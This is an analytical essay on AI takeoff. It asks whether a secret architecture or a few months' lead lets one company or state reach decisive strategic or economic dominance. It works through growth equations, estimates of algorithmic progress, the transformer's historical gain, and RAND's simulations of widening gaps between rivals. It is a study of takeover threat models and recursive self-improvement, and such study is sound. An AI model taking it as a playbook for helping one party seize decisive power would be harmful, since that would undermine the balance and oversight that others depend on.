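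In an article that O'Reilly published after GPT-5 came out, Narayanan said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors to themselves, would not break these patterns if it arrived. He was more explicit about an exception in his 2026 keynote, where he said the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He takes seriously the companies that are pursuing it and says it is achievable in the lab.

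Narayanan still doesn't expect self-improvement to bring humanlike ability, economic transformation or superintelligence with it. He treats the four as separate kinds of progress, none of which implies another. A claim of self-improvement might mean only that a model had suggested many small changes to its own design and kept those that scored well, which he calls glorified parameter search. Or it might mean that AI had replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide who contribute ideas to these systems. He expects AI to do best where a computer can check the result, as with speed and efficiency, and much worse where success is hard to define.

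Efficiency is one of the things that a computer can check, so AI might well find more savings like those from the secret architecture. But to leave its rivals behind, the company's AI would have to do more than replace the company's own staff. It would have to outdo the whole research community, on whose published work the company also depends.

In his keynote Narayanan described a project that gives AI agents a few thousand dollars and research problems from papers that are not yet public, so that the agents cannot look up the answers. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor reported on two case studies under the title *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Two cases provide some early evidence about the models of mid-2026, but not much about the next ones.

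#### Whether power needs adoption

The obvious reply is that a company can use its own model to design the next one without waiting for society to adopt AI, rebuild factories or change laws. This reply is right about research speed, and Narayanan more or less concedes it when he admits that self-improvement is possible in the lab.

Yudkowsky also expects slow adoption. In the exchange with Christiano, he predicted that world output would stay on its usual trend until a very powerful AI abruptly ended the world. He noted that designing a vaccine already takes only a day, and bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time. Self-driving cars need permission to use the roads, however good their software is. An AI that could get around such obstacles would not be slowed by them. Both he and Narayanan would therefore expect ordinary economic growth in the years before such an AI, so observing it wouldn't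 help us decide which of them is right.

Kokotajlo and Narayanan disagree about whether an AI can bring power without wide use. A cyberattack doesn't require the victim to adopt anything, but a robot economy requires somebody to build the robots, and here Narayanan's examples are more persuasive. In Kokotajlo's scenario, Israel converts its factories within months, whereas factories took four decades to make good use of electricity. The comparison is far from exact, because the owners of those factories had no superhuman advisers and no government urgently pressing them to change. Still, some delays don't come from habit or regulation. Narayanan points out that clinical trials can need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, which no amount of computation removes. Some new weapons would presumably need physical tests as well.

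Reliability is a further obstacle, including for attacks. Narayanan's team measured how consistently AI agents succeeded, how well they coped with small changes in their surroundings, whether they could detect their own failures, and how much damage those failures did. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without human supervision, and being trustworthy where the stakes are high. Disarming a major power at machine speed would seem to need all three. The leader could put people in charge of each step, but would lose some of the speed that made its lead valuable. Better models could remove this limit, and Narayanan hopes that reliability will keep improving.

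### Where the two sides would have to agree

Much of the disagreement is over a few factual questions, and a person who changed their mind about one or two of them could switch sides.

- How much of the progress in AI algorithms comes from the largest single ideas? If a few discoveries account for most of it, one secret architecture could create a large lead. If hundreds of small improvements do, Hanson is right that such leaps will be rare.
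- How much research happens inside one company? Kokotajlo wrote that if a single corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. A company that contributed only a few percent would depend on ideas that its rivals could use too.
- How much slower is research with the second-best AI? One could give the same problems to teams using the leader's current model and teams using its model from six months earlier. A small difference would support Christiano, and a very large one would support Yudkowsky.
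- Does AI research speed up far more than everything else? A follower could stay close in wealth and weapons while its AI fell hopelessly behind, and the outcome would then depend on how quickly the leader could turn better AI into better weapons.
- Can a company sell access to its AI without giving away how it works? If it can, it need not choose between money and secrecy. If customers and rivals can reconstruct the important parts, hoarding will cost it the income it needs to stay ahead.
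- Can an AI that only its developer uses disable a rival's armed forces, or does that take factories, new equipment and years of practice? Narayanan and Kapoor's argument bears on military power only in the second case.
- Would the leading company act with a government, against one, or by secretly controlling one? Both Christiano and Kokotajlo think a state could turn a technological lead into victory. They disagree about whether a company could get hold of a state's power before the state took control of the company.

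## How many months a better architecture is worth

The company with the secret architecture can train its models as if it had ten times as many chips. To express that as a clock-time lead, we can ask how long its rival needs to multiply its own effective compute by ten through ordinary growth. If the rival's effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, then

months of lead = 12 × log(gain) / log(*g*)

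According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and algorithms have become roughly 2 to 6 times more efficient each year. If computing power grows fivefold a year and algorithms become 3 times more efficient, *g* is 15 and the tenfold gain is worth about 10 months. If the rival could get no more chips and only its algorithms improved, at the same rate of 3 times a year, the gain would be worth about 25 months. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a combined growth rate of 10 times a year, which would make the gain worth exactly 12 months.

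The formula gives an upper limit on the lead because it assumes that the rival never finds the architecture. If the rival finds something as good after six months, as in the original example, it catches up then, and the lead is six months.

A follower can also cancel the gain with more chips. If the new architecture is ten times as efficient, a follower with ten times the leader's computing power has no gap to close. The number to put into the formula is therefore the efficiency gain multiplied by the leader's computing power and divided by the follower's. At 15 times a year, a follower with half the leader's chips is about 13 months behind, and one with three times as many is about 5 months behind.

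### How fast the follower's algorithms improve

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress from how much less training compute newer models need to match older ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects these estimates. In the best-known one, which Ho and colleagues derived in 2024 using language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also got about 3, using the falling price of running openly released models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) got about 3.5 from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

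Two estimates from December 2025 are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from the research group Epoch AI, has a main estimate of 6× a year, and its alternative methods give 10× and 20×. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, gives either 16× or 60×, depending on how the data are averaged. Its final estimate, which takes other evidence into account, is 20×, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 200×.

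Part of the disagreement is over whether to count distillation, in which developers train a new model on the outputs of a better one. MIRI measured how quickly the resources needed to match an existing level of capability fall, and that includes gains from distillation. The Epoch paper left distilled models out of its main estimate where it could identify them. Which rate suits a follower depends on whether the leader sells access to its best model. If it does, rivals can train on the model's outputs and may catch up at something like MIRI's rate. A lower rate is more realistic if the leader keeps the model to itself.

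MIRI's method is also fragile. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach that level. Some lines rest on only two or three models, and at one level the compute needed seems to fall 30,000-fold in a year. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic blamed the result on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When the author removed both, the higher estimate fell from 57× to 44× per year and the lower one stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly train their models to do well on the tests. Yet when asked for a forecast, the critic predicted that the compute needed to match one recent model would fall about 13-fold within a year.

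Much of this progress may have little to do with architecture. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public model recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. A recipe includes the architecture, the training procedure and its settings. At 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations per run, six years of better recipes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and six years of better data reduced it by a factor of 12. Recipes improved by 1.24 times a year, so a tenfold gain from architecture alone would exceed the entire six-year gain from recipes. Patel and Han still think work on models mattered, mainly because it made very large training runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, which small experiments can't show.

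The table gives the value of a tenfold gain at each rate.

| Yearly improvement | Estimate | Lead if only software improves | Lead if computing power also grows 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 times | Patel and Han, model recipes only | 128 months | 15 months |
| 3 times | *The Price of Progress* | 25 months | 10 months |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | 15 months | 8 months |
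| 10 times | Epoch AI, one author's best guess | 12 months | 7 months |
| 20 times | MIRI, overall view | 9 months | 6 months |
| 60 times | MIRI, higher calculation | 7 months | 5 months |

As long as the follower keeps getting more chips, the lead depends surprisingly little on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right. Raising the estimate from 3-fold a year to 60-fold only cuts the lead from ten months to five.

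### What the transformer was worth

The transformer is the best case for judging how realistic a tenfold gain from architecture is. A team mostly at Google published the design in 2017, and nearly all of today's language models use it. The leading design before it, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads a text in order and carries a running memory forward. A transformer instead uses an operation called attention to draw directly on every earlier word as it processes each one.

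In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions produced the gains of 2012 to 2023. They first changed a small modern transformer one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, saved a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate savings. Improvements evidently overlap, so if a typical one is worth 2.5%, a company may need many more than 93 to get a tenfold saving.

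They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. For each design they fitted the curve

*L* − *L*₀ = *A* × *C*<sup>−α</sup>

where *L* is the model's prediction error, *L*₀ is the error that no model can remove, *C* is the training compute, and *A* and α are constants for that design. A larger α means that the error falls faster as compute grows. It came out at 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A transformer without several of the later refinements had 0.089, almost the same as the modern one.

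The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale because the two curves have different slopes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a factor of about 77 at the scale of training runs in 2017. For 2023, they estimate that even an early transformer, with an outdated balance between model size and data, would have had a 352-fold advantage. If a rival's effective compute grew 15-fold each year, these four gains would be worth about 9, 15, 19 and 26 months.

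The later figures are very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics processors, and Epoch AI objects that the result involves "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of 3,360 for all the inventions together. That estimate would range from 485 to 35,860 if the difference between the two slopes were up to a quarter larger or smaller, and a less careful way of varying the slope gives a range from 17 to more than two million. Few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs, so better tuning might also narrow the gap.

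Still, the study is evidence against Hanson's view that progress consists mostly of many small improvements. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The switch and a better rule for balancing model size against data together account for 88%. But there was only one such switch in eleven years, and its inventors published it.

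### Architectures since 2017

The gains since then look smaller. One of the largest came from mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few parts of the network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues took a factor of 2 from earlier research, which would be worth about three months. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two other studies with much higher figures. One estimated a factor of 7 for runs of 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which would be worth about 9 months. The other estimated a factor of 20 for runs a hundred times smaller, which would be worth about 13 months. Both found that the advantage grows with scale, though they disagree about its size.

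More recently, developers have replaced much of the attention in their models with operations that need less compute. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi K3 as hybrids of this kind. They come from four companies in China and the United States, so no single company is alone in using the general idea.

Hybrids mainly reduce the compute needed to process long texts. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) compared seven architectures and found almost no difference in ordinary prediction error between the hybrids and a model with full attention. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that a different hybrid needed less training data than a transformer to reach the same error. The projected data saving grew with model size, but the hybrid's scaling exponents were statistically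 indistinguishable from the transformer's. Neither result resembles the change from LSTMs to transformers. A company running thousands of AI researchers on long documents might still value a hybrid far more than its training efficiency alone would justify.

### What changes if the gain depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues measured slopes that imply the transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. An architecture like that is hard to discover with little compute, because it looks unimpressive in a small test. The same researchers also raise the possibility of designs that do worse than existing ones in small runs and better in large ones. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that did the opposite, looking good at small scale and disappointing at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance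 capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

This favours developers who already have many chips, because they can run the tests and gain more from the result. Suppose a small company finds an architecture with the same slope as the transformer's and gains a factor of 10. A rival that had ten times the chips and copied the architecture would gain a factor of about 20. If the important breakthroughs depend on scale, the small group that Bostrom thought might make one may first need a lot of computing power.

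A gain like this also grows after someone finds it. If the company's tenfold advantage grew like the transformer's, and both companies' computing power grew 5 times a year, the advantage would be about sixteenfold a year later. That would lengthen the lead from 10 months to 12 without any new discovery. But as the advantage grew, the follower would also be more likely to find the architecture. Forethought argues that by 2026 even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it.

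Scale dependence also means that 25 months may be too low for a rival that can get no more chips. The figure assumes that the rival's algorithms would keep becoming three times as efficient each year, but some of the measured improvement came from using old inventions in ever larger training runs. Working from an earlier version of the Gundlach results, Forethought estimated that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed fixed, instead of every 7. At that pace, a tenfold gain would take about 43 months. Even that pace is generous to the rival, since nearly all of the progress at fixed compute came from the transformer. Inventions that help equally at every scale raised efficiency by a factor of only about 2.6 between 2012 and 2023, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates as roughly 9% a year.

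*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason not to assume this will continue. Developers may have found inventions that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If they didn't expect to get more chips, they might look for ways to get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

### How anyone would know about a secret architecture

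None of these studies identifies an architecture since 2017 that put one developer months ahead, and they could hardly do so, because the experiments test published designs. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 gave the company a visible lead, which DeepSeek seemed to close within months, but that advance came mainly from a new training method.

A secret architecture might still be detectable, because its owner's models would perform better than their training compute predicts. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the effects of scale, shared advances, efficiency specific to one developer, and differences between individual models. It finds that some developers do have an efficiency advantage of their own, which contributes about as much as shared advances do for smaller, cheaper models but matters less at the frontier. So far, secrets seem to have done more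 to reduce the cost of good models than to put one company ahead.

This evidence doesn't separate the effect of a better architecture from that of better data. Companies also rarely disclose how much compute their best models took, so outsiders often have to compare test scores with guesses about compute. Prices aren't conclusive either, because a company can sell below cost, and one that wanted to hide a breakthrough could use it only for internal research.

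Better evidence would probably come only afterwards, from internal records or former employees. These could show when the company first used the architecture in a large training run and when a rival first had something equally good. The time between those two dates would be the lead, so the formula would be unnecessary.

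## How a lead behaves when progress speeds up

Suppose the secret architecture leaves its owner three months ahead just as AI systems begin to do most of the research. The value of that lead depends on how fast AI is improving, but the lead may also get longer or shorter, depending on why progress has sped up. Kokotajlo's 2019 argument went wrong because he treated the lead's value and its length as one question.

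### A follower on the same path

The simplest assumption is that both companies follow the same path, with the follower reaching every point three months after the leader. Researchers often describe such a path with a single growth equation, which is the starting point of Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026):

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*<sup>*p*</sup>

Here *A* is capability, d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it grows, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *p* measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. A system twice as capable improves twice as fast if *p* is 1, and four times as fast if *p* is 2.

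When *p* is exactly 1, growth is exponential and capability doubles in a fixed time *D*. The leader has 2<sup>*t*/*D*</sup> times the starting capability at time *t*, and the follower has what the leader had one lag earlier, 2<sup>(*t* − lag)/*D*</sup>. Dividing the two gives

gap = 2<sup>lag/*D*</sup>

If the follower is three months behind, the leader's systems are 1.4 times as capable as the follower's when capability doubles every six months, 8 times as capable when it doubles every month, and about 90 times as capable when it doubles every two weeks.

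When *p* is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and in the equation capability becomes infinite on a definite date. With computing power held constant, this requires returns to research above 1, meaning that software efficiency more than doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes broadly the same thing as a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can speed up progress without more human labour or training compute.

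For *p* = 2 the solution is *A* = 1/(*k* × *s*), where *s* is the time the leader has left before that date. The follower has *s* plus the lag left, so

gap = 1 + lag/*s*

With *p* = 2, a three-month lag gives a gap of 1.25 when the leader has twelve months left and 4 when it has one month left. For any other *p* above 1, the gap is the corresponding *p* = 2 value raised to the power 1/(*p* − 1). The two gaps are therefore about 1.6 and 16 with *p* = 1.5, and about 1.1 and 2 with *p* = 3.

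When *p* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's falls towards 1. With *p* = ½, capability grows as the square of the time since growth began, so the ratio is (*t*/(*t* − lag))².

| Growth | Moment | Gap at a three-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential (*p* = ½) | 1 year after growth began | 1.8 times |
| | 5 years after growth began | 1.1 times |
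| Exponential (*p* = 1) | doubling time of 6 months | 1.4 times |
| | doubling time of 1 month | 8 times |
| | doubling time of 2 weeks | about 90 times |
| Hyperbolic (*p* = 2) | 12 months left | 1.25 times |
| | 1 month left | 4 times |
| | 1 week left | 14 times |

The gap depends on how fast capability grew over the whole three months of the lead, not just on how fast it is growing now. With *p* = 2 and one month left, capability will double within the next two weeks, but the gap is only 4. Steady growth with a two-week doubling time gives 90, because capability has then doubled every two weeks throughout the past three months. In the hyperbolic case it has only just reached that pace. So an observer who learns that a company's AI is now doubling in capability every two weeks can't infer that a rival three months behind is hopelessly outclassed without also knowing how long the company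 has kept up that pace.

#### Why the limit never arrives

Nobody expects capability to become infinite, so Forethought treats the predicted date as a sign that the equation must stop fitting before then, and asks why it would. It puts most weight on the generation time, which is how long an improvement takes to help produce the next one. An AI system has to be designed, trained and tested before it can work on its successor. If that always takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds of improvement fit before any date, and capability can't become infinite however much each round adds.

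In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, which Forethought uses as an illustration, each round of progress is shorter than the last. Computers take two years to double in speed. The AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. After the first few rounds, however, building a new generation of chips takes longer than the model allows.

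Growth can be far faster than exponential even if every generation takes the same amount of time. Suppose each generation's capability, measured against some baseline, is the square of the last one's, and the follower is one generation behind. When the leader is at 100, the follower is at 10. A generation later they are at 10,000 and 100, and a generation after that at 100 million and 10,000. The ratio between them grows from 10 to 100 to 10,000 but never becomes infinite.

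When progress comes in steps, a short lead is also less continuous than the formulas imply. If a new generation comes every six months and the follower is three months behind, both companies have the same generation half of the time.

Unlike a lead in months, a ratio also depends on how one measures capability. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, but that scale is logarithmic in a player's underlying strength, so one could equally say that they have improved exponentially. A program with eight times its rival's strength is about 360 Elo points ahead, and would stay 360 points ahead if both kept improving at the same exponential rate. Effective compute has a natural zero and unit, so ratios of it are at least well defined, though they don't directly measure how much better an AI is at any task.

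### The difference between ideas and months

The clock-time lead stays at three months under all three kinds of growth. Each company's speed depends only on its own capability, so the follower repeats the leader's history three months late. The lead changes only if the follower gets from one level of capability to the next faster or slower than the leader did.

A speed-up that reaches both companies on the same day shortens the lead in time but leaves the gap in capability unchanged. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and capability has been doubling every six months. The leader is then half a doubling ahead, which makes it 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If a new public research tool cuts the doubling time to one month for everybody, the leader is still 1.4 times as capable, but the follower now needs only two weeks to cover half a doubling, so the lead falls from three months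 to two weeks. If the leader had the tool three months before the follower did, the leader would gain three doublings in that time and the follower only half of one, and the leader would end up 8 times as capable.

Kokotajlo found a similar mistake in his own argument a few months after publishing it. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in clock time. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of months ahead.

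He compares two projects that hoard everything to two identical cars accelerating up the ramp to a motorway, one of which enters three seconds before the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The distance represents the lead in ideas, and the seconds represent the lead in clock time.

Then he supposes that the leading project makes only 10% of its progress from its own ideas and 90% from public discoveries. These discoveries are like a strong wind that supplies nine tenths of the front car's acceleration and pushes the car behind equally hard. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks greatly.

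Suppose a leader and a follower each gain 10 ideas a month, and the leader is three months ahead, so it has 30 ideas that the follower lacks. Everyone's pace then rises tenfold. The leader now gains 100 ideas a month and keeps 10 of them private, while the follower gains only the 90 public ones. At that rate the follower would need ten days to find 30 ideas, so the lead drops at once from three months to ten days. After a year the leader has kept another 120 ideas private and is 150 ahead, five times as many as at the start. But the follower would need only 50 days to find 150 ideas, so the lead measured in time is still under two months.

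How much the leader gains from its unshared ideas depends on how much each one improves capability. If each improves it by 1%, 30 unshared ideas make the leader's systems about 1.35 times as good as the follower's, and 150 make them about 4.4 times as good.

The lead in time also recovers slowly if the pace stays at its new level. In this example, it grows by about three days a month and is back at three months after two years. But if the follower keeps as many ideas private as the leader does, neither gains on the other, and the lead stays at nine days.

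Different assumptions about speed and secrecy give very different results after one year:

| Everyone's pace | Leader's private share | Lead in ideas | The same in months of progress at the old pace | Lead in clock time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | 150 | 15 | 1.7 months |
| 10 times | 30% | 390 | 39 | 5.6 months |
| 100 times | 10% | 1,230 | 123 | 1.4 months |
| 100 times | 30% | 3,630 | 363 | 5.2 months |

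The lead's length in clock time depends on the private share and hardly at all on the pace, but its size in ideas depends heavily on both. If the old pace was that of the Industrial Revolution, only the last row reaches the thirty years of progress that Kokotajlo took as his threshold for dominance. If the speed-up is at the very top of his range of 10 to 100 times, this fits his guess that a corporation doing 30% of the relevant research could reach that threshold.

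#### How much of the argument survives

The essay's author disagreed with a reader who thought the correction left the central claim sound and changed only minor details. He wrote that a gradual takeoff could still lead to a decisive strategic advantage, but that his argument for this now supported almost the opposite conclusion. The more widely progress is distributed, the more strongly the automatic shrinking of leads works against any single leader. For a project that produces a small part of total progress, keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff would be nearly as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead in the twentieth century.

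Another reader asked him whether the power to dominate would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in months. He answered "maybe" and called his own model a bit janky, since it measured power by months and then assumed that fewer months would be required as progress sped up. He would have liked historical data showing that the required lead had shrunk in proportion as the number of ideas produced each year rose. The lead in ideas seems to me the better measure, though the field has little data, because an air force is beaten by what the other side's aircraft can do, however recently they were designed. Without the historical data, the correction removes the assumption that a lead of fixed length will persist, but leaves open how much a shorter lead could do.

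He still expected spying and leaks to speed up less than research, which would help a leader, but he was unsure whether this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. He concluded only that a decisive strategic advantage was probably more likely in an AI takeoff than in earlier accelerations. He was also puzzled that his corrected model made dominance look difficult, because in his reading of history, sudden upsets in the balance of power had been common.

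### A model with both forces in it

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the American policy research institute RAND, models two rival economies with one set of equations that covers both the feedback that widens a gap and the copying that narrows it. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a state in which economic feedback widens an early lead until the follower can't restore the balance.

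Sytsma follows three gaps between leader and follower. The technology gap Δ*x* is the difference in the quality of their AI, the deployment gap Δ*z* is the difference in how widely they use it, and the hardware gap Δ*h* is the difference in the chips, data centres and energy available to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. Zero means parity, 0.69 means a factor of 2, and 4.6 means a factor of 100. The equations are:

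rate of change of Δ*x* = φ + λ<sub>x</sub>Δ*x* + β × min(Δ*z*, Δ*h*)

rate of change of Δ*z* = ξ + ρΔ*x* + λ<sub>z</sub>Δ*z* − τ × max(Δ*z* − Δ*h*, 0)

rate of change of Δ*h* = ψ + μΔ*y* + λ<sub>h</sub>Δ*h*

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the head start. They give the leader some extra growth for a limited period and then fade. Δ*y* is the income gap, which in the simplest case equals Δ*x* + Δ*z*. The other symbols describe how the gaps affect themselves and one another:

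| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λ<sub>x</sub> | effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ<sub>z</sub> | the same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ<sub>h</sub> | the same for hardware | −0.37 to about −0.10 |
| β | how much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | how much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | how much extra income turns into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
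| τ | how strongly a lack of hardware holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The most important of these is λ<sub>x</sub>. When it is negative, copying and catch-up close the technology gap. At −0.14, the gap halves in about five years if nothing else affects it. When λ<sub>x</sub> is positive, better AI helps its owner build still better AI, so the gap grows faster as it widens. At 0.50, it doubles every 17 months. Because the gap is a logarithm, a leader that starts out twice as good is four times as good after 17 months, 16 times after 34, and 256 times after 51.

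Sytsma bases some of the table's values on evidence. The range for deployment comes from the spread of smartphones, which took about four years to go from 10% to 50% of people, and the range for hardware comes from the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The values of μ run from today's spending on cloud infrastructure to wartime-scale mobilisation. Sytsma admits that there is no precedent for estimating β and ρ.

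#### When the gaps widen

If hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, the technology and deployment gaps affect only each other. They widen without limit if either of two conditions holds:

λ<sub>x</sub> + λ<sub>z</sub> > 0

β × ρ > λ<sub>x</sub> × λ<sub>z</sub>

The sum is positive when self-improvement in technology is stronger than the tendency of deployment to even out. Sytsma associates this with an intelligence explosion. The condition on the products describes what he calls a development flywheel, in which wide use produces experience that improves the AI, and better AI spreads more widely. This condition can hold even when each gap would close on its own. Suppose λ<sub>x</sub> and λ<sub>z</sub> are both −0.20, so that each gap by itself would halve in three and a half years. Their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.25, their product is 0.0625, which is larger, so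 the two gaps keep each other growing.

Any positive λ<sub>x</sub> satisfies the condition on the products, because λ<sub>z</sub> is always negative in the simulations. A positive λ<sub>x</sub> can still fail the condition on the sum.

A hardware shortage weakens the flywheel because the leader can't use its AI as widely as it wants. It also creates a second loop, in which the leader spends its extra income on hardware, uses more AI, learns from that use and earns more. With quick investment, this loop widens the gap when β × μ > λ<sub>x</sub> × (λ<sub>h</sub> + μ), so scarce hardware can protect the leader. Slow investment mostly delays the result.

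#### What the simulations found

Sytsma drew the parameters at random from the ranges above, gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and simulated 20 years in each run. Sytsma did 500 runs for each combination of head start and speed of investment. "Fast capital" means that investment adjusts at once to differences in productivity.

| Head start | Capital | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays under 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
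|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| | slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| | slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| | slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| | slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

About a fifth of the runs converge whatever the head start. A longer head start makes a 100-fold income gap more common. With fast capital, the gap appears in 45.8% of runs with a 3-month head start and 62.0% of runs with a 24-month head start. To go from equal incomes to a 100-fold gap in 20 years, the leader's income has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

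Of the 2,024 runs that reached that point, 1,942, or 96%, had a positive λ<sub>x</sub>. Another 80 depended on the loop through hardware, and only two on the flywheel alone, because a fast enough flywheel usually runs short of hardware. The runs with a positive λ<sub>x</sub> took about ten years on average. Sytsma's shorter account, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a minimum of about three years for these runs and a median of 14.5 years for runs without a positive λ<sub>x</sub>.

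Sytsma also let the follower respond once the leader's income reached five times the follower's. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains and slows its research. In "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. When technology was self-reinforcing, even the strongest denial prevented a 100-fold gap in only 11.5% of cases and otherwise delayed it by a little over a year. Containment prevented the gap in under 1% of cases. Without self-reinforcing technology, strong denial worked in 93% of cases. Acting earlier helped. Even with self-reinforcing technology, strong denial at the earliest trigger prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps.

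### Testing the model

The shares in these tables depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they don't show that a three-month lead has a 46% chance of becoming overwhelming. He drew λ<sub>x</sub> uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which puts it above zero in about five runs in eight. Those runs assume that a technology gap reinforces itself, which is most of what the two sides disagree about, and all of them diverge in this model.

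About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λ<sub>x</sub>, and 1,942 of them, roughly 78%, reached the 100-fold gap. Of the 1,500 or so with a negative λ<sub>x</sub>, 82 did, about 5%. Someone who thought self-reinforcement 20% likely would therefore get an overall share of about 20%, and someone who thought it 80% likely would get about 63%. These figures still depend on the other ranges. For example, half of the positive values of λ<sub>x</sub> are above 0.25, where the gap doubles in under three years.

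The steady 20% of converging runs is also less informative than it looks, because in a linear model like this one, whether the gap eventually closes depends only on the coefficients, not on the size or length of the head start. The small differences between the rows come from random sampling.

A widening gap can also grow so slowly that a follower might hardly notice it, even while technically facing a decisive economic advantage. Among the runs that diverged without reaching 100-fold, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only 1.3 times the follower's. The gap in the flywheel example above also grows slowly, taking about 14 years to double.

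#### A three-month head start is not a three-month lag

In the RAND simulations, a three-month head start means that the leader's technology grows faster than the follower's for three months, typically by 0.5 per year on the logarithmic scale. By the end of that period, the leader's technology is about 13% better, not counting a little extra growth while the advantage fades. If capability doubles every six months, a 13% gap puts the follower about one month behind, rather than three. A typical head start of 24 months makes the leader's technology 2.7 times as good, which puts the follower under nine months behind at that pace.

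A simplified run, with deployment ignored and λ<sub>x</sub> set to 0.50, shows why the length of a lead still affects the timing. A leader whose gap starts at 0.125 takes 7.2 years to reach 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, while one whose gap starts at 1.0 takes three years. Going from a 50-fold to a 100-fold lead takes four months, which explains why Sytsma's results barely changed when he set the threshold at 50.

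#### A growth rate in the wrong place

The upper limit of 0.50 for λ<sub>x</sub> has a more serious problem. Sytsma begins with software efficiency doubling every six months, or growing by about 1.4 per year on a log scale. He supposes that automated research quadruples this rate, so the leader gains an extra 3 × 1.4 each year. He then assumes that half of software progress counts towards the quality of the technology and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up. The result is about 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.50.

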